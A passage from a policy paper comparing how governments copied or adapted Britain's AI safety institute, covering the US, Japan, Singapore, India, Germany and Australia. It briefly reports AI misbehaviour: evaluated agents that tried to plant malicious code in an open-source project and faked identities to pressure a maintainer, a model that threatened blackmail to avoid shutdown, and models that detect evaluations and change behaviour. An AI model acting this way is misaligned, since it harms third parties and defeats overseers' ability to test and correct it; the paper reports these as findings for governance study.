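| Own testing | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| No regulatory powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special hiring or pay | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Undecided | Unclear |
| Direct access to ministers | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Developer agreements | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Has legal powers instead |
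| Degree of transfer | Combination | Combination | Inspiration | Inspiration | Combination | Inspiration at most |
| Main sources | NIST; MeriTalk; Bennet | Japan AI Safety Institute; Araujo and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations; Araujo and colleagues | Wählisch; Centre for Future Generations | Pralle and colleagues; Wählisch | Centre for Future Generations; Variengien and Martinet |

None of these bodies is a copy in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense. The American institute is the closest to the British one, but it combines British-style testing with NIST's work on standards. Japan mixed British, American and domestic elements. Germany has combined the British mission with an arrangement like the French one, and its institute's name includes both "safety" and "security", which Britain has used one after the other.

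Singapore and France are cases of inspiration, because a foreign example led them to reorganise or relabel work that their own institutions could already do. India is probably a case of inspiration too. The EU gave the role of an institute to an office it had designed for another purpose. South Korea, Canada and Australia look like cases of emulation, since each took the idea of a dedicated institute and found its own host for it, but better evidence could change that classification.

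Britain influenced other countries' institutes even though none copied its model exactly. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Britain often helped other countries to set up their institutes. Several of these also use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. An institute with a very different structure from Britain's can therefore run its tests in much the same way, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of shared professional norms would predict.

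### The first wave and after

Araujo and colleagues put the British, American and Japanese institutes in a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their functions were research, standards and international cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. They were meant to be small and specialised, with responsibility for only part of a government's work on AI.

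They suggested that a second wave might follow, with more emphasis on innovation and the benefits of AI. They thought France might start it and that it could appeal to developing countries such as India, where people in the policy debate were especially interested in health, education and agriculture. They did not analyse this second wave because too little information was available in August 2024.

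Even the original group was not very uniform. Japan's institute answers to a council of 12 ministries and agencies and devotes much of its effort to guidance for business, so it is less like a nimble specialist body than the other two are. The American institute has since moved towards the second type. Its mission now includes "harnessing" AI as well as securing it, and its name refers to innovation.

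Germany does not fit the prediction neatly either. It set up its institute long after the first wave, but the institute began with a narrow focus on the security and safety of advanced models and has no regulatory role. In a second phase, the German government wants it to assess the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and to pass security findings on to business and civil society. The institute may therefore begin as a first-wave institute and come to resemble a second-wave one.

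In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan use "second wave" differently, for later institutes in countries including India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel. The plans on their list vary. Canada had a dedicated institute by then, Germany had not yet decided to have one, and Brazil had announced an institute for environmental applications. A country can belong to their second wave simply because it acted later, whereas Araujo and colleagues expected second-wave institutes to have a different purpose.

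The later institutes differ from the earlier ones more clearly in organisation than in purpose. France, India and Germany all built theirs by linking existing bodies, which none of the first three governments had done. South Korea, Canada and Australia also acted after the first wave, but each chose a single main host. A country whose relevant specialists already work in several places has good reason to link them, whether it acts early or late.

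### Cheap features and visible ones

If governments mainly wanted the status of having an institute, the features that spread most should be easy to adopt and easy for outsiders to see. The lack of regulatory powers is the only feature that all five national institutes in the table share fully. It is easy to adopt because it requires no legislation or enforcement staff. But it is weak evidence of copying, because a new body has no regulatory powers unless someone grants them.

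Testing does not fit this explanation so well. It needs skilled staff, computing power and access to models, yet all six bodies in the table do some testing or have a role in it. Inspect does not fit either, because it is cheap to adopt but hardly anyone outside the field would notice that a government was using it. Cost seems to explain the pattern better than visibility does. Governments readily took the advisory role and free software, but were slower to build separate organisations with their own technical staff.

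There is little sign that other governments adopted Britain's special hiring arrangements or direct access to ministers in full. These features are the hardest to see from outside, and the entries for them are mostly unclear, so the apparent lack of adoption could reflect gaps in the evidence. The United States and Japan could not have copied the hiring exceptions at the start, because Britain arranged them in 2024, after both countries had announced their institutes.

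The coding cannot show why a government kept or dropped a feature, so a government that learned from Britain and one that wanted only the status of having an institute can have the same entries in the table. Germany's virtual institute could be an easy way to have something to announce, or a sensible way to use the country's existing experts while lawyers settle the permanent form. Placing an institute in a standards agency may be convenient, or it may reflect a judgement that standards will matter more than tests.

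Decisions that a government has debated openly reveal more about its motives than the name or mission it chooses for an institute. In discussing pay and flexibility, Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of making the German institute a federally owned limited company. If Germany did this to compete for specialists, it would be spending money and political effort on a change few outsiders would notice, which would be better evidence that it wanted the institute's work done.

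## What governments could have learned from British results

To learn from another country's policy, officials have to see what it achieved there, judge whether it would achieve the same at home, and revise their view of it accordingly.

An AI safety institute could "work" in at least four senses, and each needs different evidence:

- a government can hire people able to test frontier models, and developers will let them do it;
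- these people find problems that developers missed or kept quiet about;
- the findings change what developers or ministers do;
- another institute, in another country, adds something to what the British one already does.

British success could be a reason not to build a German institute, because when British testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, people in Germany get the safer model too. Officials would also have to ask whether their own country has the conditions Britain had, such as a frontier developer in the capital, which few countries have. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says the British institute recruited from London-based Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and that this helped companies to trust it.

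### What Britain had published when each government decided

The British institute published its first substantial evaluation results in May 2024, six months after its launch.

| Government | Decision announced | British evaluation results by then |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 November 2023 | None; Britain launched its institute the next day |
| Japan | December 2023 | None |
| European Union | Design work from 2021, office opened in early 2024 | None |
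| Canada | April 2024 | None |
| Singapore and South Korea | May 2024 | First results, in the same month |
| India and France | 30 and 31 January 2025 | Eight months of results |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | Eighteen months of results |
| Germany | 8 June 2026 | Two years of results |

Six of the ten adopters acted before British results could have influenced them. Singapore and South Korea announced their plans the same month the results came out, but governments rarely design an institute that quickly.

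The United States is the clearest case of a government that had no British results to learn from. When it announced its institute, the British one was still only a promise Sunak had made in a speech six days earlier. The American government gave the job to NIST, and an official who wanted someone to measure what AI models can do could have thought of NIST without British help. Britain may have affected the date, because the American government knew the Bletchley summit was coming and had reason to bring something to it, but that motive would be diplomatic and unrelated to results. Japan followed a month later, when the British institute had published its plans but no findings.

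These governments may have learned from the taskforce that preceded the institute, which had been at work since the spring of 2023. Bitkom's position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) cites the taskforce's first progress report as evidence that Britain had recruited leading researchers and specialists from AI companies within 11 weeks. By November 2023, a foreign government could therefore have learned that a state can hire such people quickly, but not whether they would find anything or whether developers would act on their findings.

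Another reply is that governments could reason about the problem themselves and did not need British results. Sunak complained that developers were marking their own homework, and an official in Tokyo or Ottawa could accept that argument without seeing a single test. Acting early on an argument can also be sensible. An institute without regulatory powers is fairly cheap and easy to close, whereas waiting two years for evidence would have left governments unable to examine two years of new models.

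A government that acted early set up its institute too soon to learn from the British institute's results, but it may still have wanted the work done. If it set up its institute as an experiment, it should have checked the British findings afterwards and adjusted its own institute's work.

The dates show that India, France and Australia could have learned from British results, but not that they did. Officials citing a particular British finding, or changing a design because of one, would be better evidence. Such evidence is most likely to be found in Germany, which decided last and after a long public debate.

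### The British record by 2026

CEPA says that governments, companies and researchers rely on the institute's evaluations of more than 30 frontier models, and that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Granados Hernández, who wrote the assessment, is not a disinterested judge, because she is a Google public policy fellow at the think tank and Google DeepMind is one of the developers that give the institute access.

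The evaluation that mattered most in Germany was of Claude Mythos. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release and gave the British institute access. Within a week, Granados Hernández writes, the institute published its evaluation, warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

One way to measure this ability is to count how many steps of a cyberattack a model completes on its own. An intruder might have to find a way into a network, steal a password and move to a second machine before reaching anything valuable, so a model that gets stuck early is much less dangerous than one that keeps going. The German think tank cep, citing a British study and the institute's post on Mythos, reports that models went from fewer than 2 steps to more than 20 in less than two years. A ministry in another country could use that trend without having its own laboratory.

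The institute also tests safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. CEPA says the vulnerabilities would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. That claim is probably too strong, because someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still needs materials and skill.

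In another evaluation, the AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is a rough estimate of how long governments have to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model before anyone can download a model that has it. The comparison may have come too late for the German decision. The institute has also run large experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published them in *Science*.

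### Whether the results changed anything

The GPT-5 tests are the best evidence that the institute changes what developers do, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have found the same vulnerabilities itself. The institute's influence depends on private conversations, and there is little public record of them. Wählisch points out that companies can cite government testing in their reports on a model without disclosing what the testers found, how the company responded or whether the institute was satisfied.

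Independent assessments deal mostly with quality. CEPA reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, judged that the British institute had done "world-leading work". That is a reason to trust its tests, but even good tests may have no effect on a model's release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the institute and five other ways of governing AI on criteria from political theory, such as whether an outside body could halt a system. The ratings are one analyst's judgements about how well each arrangement is designed. The paper also notes that recent models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, so even a careful test may be misleading.

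There is less evidence about the institute's influence on ministers. Bitkom says other British departments now regularly ask the institute for advice and support. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, promised it a significant role in shaping technical standards. Narayan also compared the present with 1833, when Britain created factory inspectors because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is awkward for the institute, whose staff have nothing to enforce. None of this identifies a decision that a minister would have made differently without the institute.

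The institute also had a serious failure. In July 2026, Wählisch reports, AI agents it was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. Its own team found the problem, disclosed it and set out to change its testing practices. Dolowitz and Marsh would call this an opportunity for a negative lesson. It came a few weeks before Germany's institute opened.

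### How Germany decided

German campaigners first argued for an AI security institute by pointing to other countries. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, complained that only Germany and Italy remained outside the international network. They wrote in March 2025 that the leading AI nations were in a race and Germany was not even in the stadium. Their think tank, Kira, sent the article to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and two other ministries. The June 2026 version of Kira's entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *AI Security Institute* (2025), gives the more practical reason that an independent scientific institute would detect AI-related threats to national security early and advise the government on them.

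Germany's federal government was not persuaded at first. In July 2025 it answered questions from the opposition party AfD, including whether it would set up a central body to test AI systems that can modify themselves (Bundesregierung, 2025). In reply, it referred to a forthcoming law on market surveillance, pointed to the EU AI Office for the supervision of general-purpose models, and said that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) needed new powers over the cybersecurity of AI. It also described the Seoul declaration as covering research programmes and regulators as well as institutes. On that reading, Germany could cooperate without founding an institute.

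The AfD had asked about tests in which Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. In the same document, the government replied that it had no further information about them. By then the British institute had been publishing evaluations for 14 months.

Researchers continued to call for a German institute. Pralle and colleagues mention an October 2025 proposal for one with a broad remit. This is probably the concept described in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, by researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA centre for information security. Kevin Baum, a co-author and CERTAIN board member, warned against simply building another centre and further fragmenting German research. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety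 Report published*, its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, called for an institute that would continuously advise the government and said other major AI nations were a step ahead.

CERTAIN says the Mythos model made the question of a German institute more urgent, because the British institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in its release. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to found an institute. According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), it was to pool the capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks. Newswav reports that the council also discussed the Middle East at that meeting and ordered a review of the laws on essential supplies in a crisis, so the institute was part of a security agenda.

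The next day the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he wanted world-leading experts who could quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government. Newswav describes the institute as modelled on the British one, though this may be the news agency's phrase. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* attributes the comparison to Bitkom. The minister's remarks show that the government wanted testing, but not that it had studied the results of British testing.

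Bitkom had looked at Britain more closely. Its paper opens with Mythos, cites the British evaluation, and argues that the government doesn't know in enough detail what frontier models can do. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, to match the British budget, but would release the money only as the institute hired first-rate specialists. That condition suggests Bitkom cared about more than just having an institute.

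Yet most of the British successes that Bitkom lists are inputs or signs of reputation: the budget, more than 250 staff, the speed of hiring, conference papers and the article in *Science*. Bitkom does not mention the GPT-5 fixes. It also has an interest in the British model, because its members include nearly all the large global technology companies and it wants an institute with no power to regulate them.

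A core team was at work by early August, and the formal announcement followed on 31 August. why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) names the digital and interior ministries as joint founders. Several states had wanted to host the institute. Pralle and colleagues write that the Saarland offered to pay its rent for a time. They cite reports that the government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises.

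### How much Mythos explains

There is good evidence that cyber capabilities prompted the decision. CADE's *Germany plans AI safety institute to assess risks of advanced models* says the decision followed discussions in the National Security Council about how more capable AI affects cybersecurity. Pralle and colleagues read the decision as referring mainly to cybersecurity, and Wählisch says the idea of an institute gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the German financial system. Less than a year earlier, the government had answered 30 questions about AI risks without mentioning a plan for an institute.

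Others shared the concern. KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), a lobbying register entry by the German AI industry association, calls for an institute to prepare Germany for AI-assisted cyberattacks. In July, the European Commission's *Kommission legt EU-Aktionsplan für Cybersicherheit und künstliche Intelligenz vor* (2026) announced a plan to deal with the same threat across the EU. Both came after the German decision, so they cannot have caused it, but they make it less likely that the German government invented a security reason for something it wanted anyway.

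Mythos cannot be the whole explanation, because the proposals were more than a year old and the Seoul pledge was two years old. Italy, which Fox and Leicht had named alongside Germany, faced the same model and seems not to have founded an institute. Most plausibly, ministers already had a design from campaigners and foreign examples, and Mythos gave them a reason to use it in June 2026. Without the British example, the council might have expanded the BSI instead, as the government was planning in 2025.

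This favours a functional explanation of the timing, but the British evaluation of Mythos was evidence about the model's danger, not evidence that an institute is a good response to it. The episode did seem to show that a government with trusted testers gets to see a dangerous model early, while others wait. Pralle and colleagues similarly say that Germany depends on what partner institutions abroad are willing to share, even though national security remains each EU member's own responsibility. Early access is therefore a good answer to the question of what another institute would add.

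However, having an institute was not enough to secure access. When Anthropic chose whom to involve, eight institutes besides the British and American ones existed or were starting up, and by CERTAIN's account none of them took part. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government rests on Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But Canada and Australia also belong to that alliance, so membership was not enough either. Bitkom credits the British institute's research, saying it persuades developers to share unreleased models because they benefit from the testers' competence.

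Governments may not need an institute to get early access to models. The BSI was in contact with Anthropic before Germany had an institute, and The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would receive access to Mythos. If German officials wanted early access, the British example gave them more reason to copy the British institute's hiring and research than its name.

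## Imitation under uncertainty

Six of the ten governments that followed Britain acted too early to have learned from its institute's results. DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis about uncertainty offers another explanation: when nobody knows how to govern a technology, governments copy a peer that looks successful. Four signs would support it:

- a government borrows the name of a foreign body;
- it gives the name to an organisation it already has, without new functions, staff or money;
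- it sets targets by pointing to the peer, without estimating what the work requires;
- it decides without much discussion of alternatives.

A borrowed name is the weakest of these signs of imitation, because a name is easy to copy and may be useful. A borrowed staffing target is stronger evidence, since a ministry that has worked out how many people it needs can usually explain how it reached the number. A lack of debate is hard to establish, because officials may have argued in private.

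### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

Singapore is the clearest case of relabelling. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that regulates and promotes the country's digital industry, gave the role of AI safety institute to the university-based Digital Trust Centre. The centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the decision to 22 May 2024, the second day of the AI summit in Seoul.

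The centre already had funding when it took on the new role. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* describes a S$50 million investment by IMDA and the National Research Foundation. Aw's *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities* gives the period as five years, which works out at S$10 million a year. The Digital Trust Centre still names this grant, which began in October 2022, as its source of funding, and says it "also houses" the institute. The new title therefore seems to have brought little or no new money, and the institute presumably shares the grant with the centre's other research. IMDA, as a partner, may pay for some of the work from its own budget. It is unclear whether the centre hired anyone for the new role.

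The centre's work changed more than its funding. At its launch, it was meant to develop "trust technologies", such as tools for analysing data without exposing private information and for verifying how an AI system performs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes a narrower job, which is to drive the country's AI evaluation and testing and help fill gaps in AI safety science worldwide. The Japan AI Safety Institute credits its Singaporean counterpart with providing language-model testing tools intended as a basis for international standards.

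Singapore did not get its interest in testing from Britain, however. When it launched the centre, before Britain's taskforce existed, it had already released A.I. Verify, a toolkit that companies could use to show that their own AI systems behaved responsibly. That is quite different from a state body testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so the focus on frontier models may well have come from abroad. But the government had been working on AI testing for two years, so it had some knowledge of the subject when it chose an institutional model.

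Singapore's reuse of an existing centre fits both readings. A government that wanted a place among the institutes at little cost would have done this, but so would a small country that already had suitable researchers and wanted to start testing quickly. The date also fits both, since Seoul offered an audience for the announcement and a convenient place to tell foreign colleagues whom to contact. The name looks borrowed, though much of the work has local origins. Better evidence of Singapore's motives should come in 2027, when the five-year grant runs out and the government has to decide whether to pay for testing separately.

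### Japan's target of 200 staff

Japan's institute describes itself as the third, after the British and American ones. For its Japanese name, the government spelled out the English words "safety institute" in the script used for foreign terms instead of translating them. Japanese borrows many technical terms this way, so the name is weaker evidence of imitation than the staffing target.

At a meeting of the cabinet's AI headquarters on 19 December 2025, Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, referred to growing anxiety about the safety of AI. She told two ministers to bring in people from industry, universities and every ministry, and to aim for an organisation of 200 people, "on a par with Britain". The Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第３回）議事概要* (2025), list this as the second of her seven instructions to ministers.

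Takaichi gave no estimate of how many people the work needed. Thirteen other members of the government spoke, and none mentioned the figure in their recorded remarks. This is weak evidence, because the meeting lasted only ten minutes and such meetings usually approve what officials have already prepared. But the documents from before and after the meeting don't contain an estimate either.

A week earlier, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported that a draft of the national AI plan proposed immediately doubling the institute's staff of about 30. Members of an expert panel had asked for numerical targets for how many citizens use AI and how much the country invests in it. The government refused because it thought such targets premature.

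On the day of Takaichi's order, a committee of her Liberal Democratic Party published an emergency proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). It asked the government to use the British institute as a benchmark for the quality and number of staff, and to aim first for 60 people. Four days later Japan's cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), in which the immediate goal is still to double the staff, "benchmarking against the scale" of the British institute. The plan gives the British figures as about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million.

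A staffing estimate based on need would have started from the expected workload. If officials expected 12 important models a year and wanted six people to spend four weeks testing each, they would need 288 person-weeks, or six or seven full-time testers. They would then add people to build tools, study new risks and run the office. Whether the total was 40 or 400, others could check the assumptions behind it.

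Using Britain as the benchmark gave Japan a much higher staffing target than using the United States would have. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), which set out plans for the institute in April 2026, says it had overwhelmingly fewer staff and less money than its British and American counterparts. A table in the document lists 31 people in Japan (some of whom also had other jobs), more than 200 in Britain and about 30 in the United States. The American number dated from 2024 and came with a target of 80. By these figures, Japan's headcount was level with that of the United States. The prime minister's figure of 200 came from the comparison with Britain, while matching the American target would have meant asking for 80 people.

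Japan did have practical reasons to want a larger institute. The economy ministry's case for more money, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (METI, 2026), points out that the British institute builds its own evaluation tools, while Japan's has too few people and too little money to do its job properly. Japan's Cabinet Office was blunter. It found that the institute could not build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, and did not check models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make them misbehave. It also acknowledged that another national institute had created a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which Japan had shared with other countries under the safety institute's name.

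The ruling party's proposal also had practical aims. The party wanted foreign developers to commission the institute to test frontier models before release, and it wanted stronger evaluation of cyber abilities. In October 2025 the institute had signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods and developing tools. The party also asked for the power to pay specialists more than civil servants, a change few people abroad would notice. The government could have spent much less if it cared only about appearances, but it set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute in its supplementary budget for 2025, up from ¥380 million in the previous year's.

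Once officials began to fill posts, they paid more attention to tasks. Japan's Cabinet Office planned to second 13 people from the ministries:

- five to write safety guidelines for particular industries and work on data quality and certification;
- three to work on security;
- three to run the organisation;
- one to work with foreign institutes;
- one to survey how people use and misuse AI.

The accompanying roadmap shows 60 staff in the first year and 100 by the third, but gives no date for reaching 200. In a draft revision of the national plan, Japan's Cabinet Office asks for more people with technical expertise, but the section on governance gives no number and does not use Britain as a benchmark.

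Officials also seriously compared alternative designs, though more than two years after Japan founded its institute. They identified three approaches, all foreign: direct testing by the government in Britain and the United States, legal rules in the EU, and reliance on open-source software and researchers in Singapore, Canada and South Korea. They proposed combining the best of all three. Companies and public bodies would develop benchmarks together, and the government would be able to use them itself.

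Several of the Japanese facts fit both readings. A government might look to the country with the strongest institute because it wants better testing or because it wants to be seen as that country's equal. Secondments from every ministry could spread expertise across government or simply raise the headcount quickly. The April document gives leadership in international rule-making as a reason to expand, and Takaichi's instructions also called for an AI summit in Japan as soon as possible. A country might want standing so that it can influence the rules, but it would also need competent testers for other countries to take its proposals seriously.

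### India's different emphasis

India discussed the model before adopting it. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reported that the Indian government had announced public consultations on an institute when seven other jurisdictions already had some version of one. The consultations count against the idea that India copied the model without thinking, although governments also consult on how to carry out decisions they have already made.

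Critics of the institutes feared that a narrow focus on safety would draw attention away from AI's other harms, or that it would hold back innovation and make a country less competitive. A new institute might also duplicate the work of existing bodies, and it might be less critical of developers because it depended on them for access. Araujo and colleagues, whose survey Iyer was discussing, thought some duplication was acceptable, but the other objections are harder to answer for a country whose priorities differ from Britain's.

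India had different priorities. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a report by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes a policy that puts innovation first and relies on companies to regulate themselves and disclose information voluntarily. The government subsidises computing power for projects it considers important. It is most interested in multilingual models and in applications that could help an overstretched state deliver public services.

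These aims call for different tests. A health service that wants to use a chatbot in a dozen languages needs to know whether the advice is equally reliable in all of them. British testers are unlikely to find out, but their results on cyberattacks or biological weapons apply to the same models in India. A government that wanted to add something useful could therefore sensibly leave much of the frontier work to others. India would then depend on what foreign governments chose to share, as Germany did before it had an institute.

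In January 2025 the government decided to create an institute as a network of partner institutions within its existing AI programme. It kept the name but changed the organisation and much of the purpose. According to the Takshashila Institution, the institute was still being established at the end of that year.

India may have chosen a foreign label to give a domestic programme standing or to make it easier to work with other institutes. The slow start is consistent with either motive, since a government that wanted only standing would have had little reason to hurry after the announcement, but agreements with several universities also take time. The different emphasis is better evidence that India had thought about its own needs, though it doesn't show that the network can meet them.

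### Imitation as a shortcut

Copying a peer can be a sensible decision. Suppose a government could either find the right design for an institute through research or copy Britain's and risk a bad fit. If there is a 30% chance of a bad fit that would cost £10 million to correct, the expected cost of copying is £3 million. Copying is then the better choice if the research, including the cost of having no testers in the meantime, would cost more than £3 million.

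In late 2023, copying probably made more sense than researching alternatives, because there was little evidence to find and a bad choice was easy to reverse. British help and free testing software also made copying easier. A government could therefore have reason to copy Britain even if it suspected another design might be slightly better.

The argument is weaker for Japan's target of 200 specialists, which is a much larger commitment than adopting a name. By December 2025 Britain had been publishing results for 19 months, so officials had the time and the evidence to work out what Japan needed. The British figure may still have been useful politically, because a prime minister who wants ministries to give up staff needs a number that they can understand and can't easily dispute.

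A shared name also has practical value. A foreign official looking for Singapore's model testers might not think to call a "digital trust centre". In its map of the international network, the Japan AI Safety Institute separates countries with an AI safety institute from those with an "AISI-equivalent" institution, and it has to explain that the French body and the EU AI Office belong in the second group. Countries that use the standard name avoid this small but recurring confusion. The advantage lasts only as long as the name stays standard, and Britain and the United States both changed theirs in 2025.

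Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further and argue that other countries set up similar bodies partly in recognition of Britain's success. That would be learning. The dates make it implausible for the founding of the Japanese and Singaporean institutes, but not for the later expansion of Japan's. The Japanese cabinet called the British institute one of the world's leading institutions, and the economy ministry cited its tools. Even so, the figures in the cabinet's plan covered the British institute's staff and money, not what its testers had found.

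A government that copies as a shortcut still wants the work done, so imitation is weaker evidence that a government wants status than the theory suggests. Such a government should later check whether the copied design suits it, as Japan began to do in 2026. The shortcut also depends on someone else having done the research. If every government takes it, nobody learns whether a different kind of institute would work better, which is a good reason to watch India's.

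## Summit pledges and the network of institutes

Besides observing Britain's example, leaders and ministers from most of the governments that founded AI safety institutes met at summits, where they praised the idea of an institute and signed statements about it. Such meetings can create a norm, meaning a shared expectation about what a responsible government does. A government without the institution may then have to explain why, and a minister who wants one can cite the norm in support. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, had spread science ministries in a similar way decades earlier.

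In the UK government's May 2024 press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that "numerous countries" had followed Britain's example, and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan said they had followed a "call to arms". The release names three of these countries: the United States, Japan and Singapore. Singapore did not designate its institute until the day after the release.

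### What governments signed in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a declaration and an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the annex, which appears in full in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders "commend the collective work to create or expand" publicly backed bodies that work on AI safety, including AI safety institutes. They also describe a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They list steps they might take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations, but none of them promises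 to found an institute.

The declaration is no stricter. In the text published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A country with a regulator or a research programme could therefore say it was already doing its part, which was roughly the German government's view in 2025, before it changed its position.

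On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed on a broader statement. They planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". This wording implied that every country had a suitable body, although most had no institute.

Of the ten countries that signed the Statement of Intent, all except Italy now have an institute. Of the 17 other countries in the ministerial statement, only India seems to have founded one. But signing cannot explain most of this difference, because Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had announced their institutes before the summit, and Singapore and South Korea announced theirs during it. Of the remaining four signatories, Australia, France and Germany later founded institutes. Three out of four is still far more than one out of 17, but all four are rich countries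 with large research sectors and close ties to Britain and the United States. Those ties could explain both why their leaders signed and why three of them founded institutes.

### A network with loose rules of entry

Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, announced plans for the network as the summit began. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the network would include institutes and "other government-backed scientific offices". Britain credited the network to its own leadership, while *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the American think tank CSIS, called it an opportunity to extend American leadership. Both countries could gain standing from a network whose other members were following them.

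The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but were not members, whereas Kenya was a member despite having joined only the ministerial statement. Kenya and Australia didn't have institutes, and France had yet to name one.

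The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as institutes and "government mandated offices". They planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The plans for all four areas include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members could decide how much to share. South Korea committed US$1.8 million a year for four years and Australia committed A$2.2 million a year to research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

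In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The membership stayed the same, but the name no longer implies that every member has an institute, or that safety is the institutes' main purpose.

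India has an institute but is not on the network membership list that the British institute published in 2026. A country can also belong to the network without having an institute.

### Australia's commitment

Australia belonged to the network for a year before it announced an institute. It signed the Statement of Intent in May 2024, joined the network in November and took part in joint tests in 2025. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the February test drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, CSIRO. The government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists outside organisations for the July test, including Gradient Institute and Mileva Security Labs.

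On 25 November 2025 Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced that his department would host an AI safety institute, with funding to follow in the government's mid-year budget update. He expected it to open in early 2026. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Australian government, 2025), the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, says that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" at the Seoul summit and was now doing so. Ayres also said that Australia had signed up to the institute in Seoul.

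That is a stronger commitment than the one Australia signed. Australian officials may have given their counterparts a private assurance, or ministers may have thought that joining a network of institutes implied founding one. Ministers may also have found it easier to defend new spending as a promise to allies. In any of these cases, the government was treating a statement that only praised institutes as a reason to have one 18 months later.

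The ministers also gave practical reasons for the institute. It would test and monitor models, look for emerging risks and advise on gaps in regulation or in the government's own capabilities. Charlton argued that any rules written that day would be out of date within six to twelve months, so the government needed a body that could keep learning. Ayres wanted Australia to lead in developing global norms, which is partly a wish for international status. Neither minister mentioned any British findings, though Britain had been publishing evaluations for 18 months.

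Australia's delay suggests that the pledge had little force by itself. Australia could have announced an institute at the Seoul or San Francisco meetings, when other governments were watching, but it waited until it was ready to publish a national AI plan. The pledge probably helped ministers justify the institute more than it made them want one.

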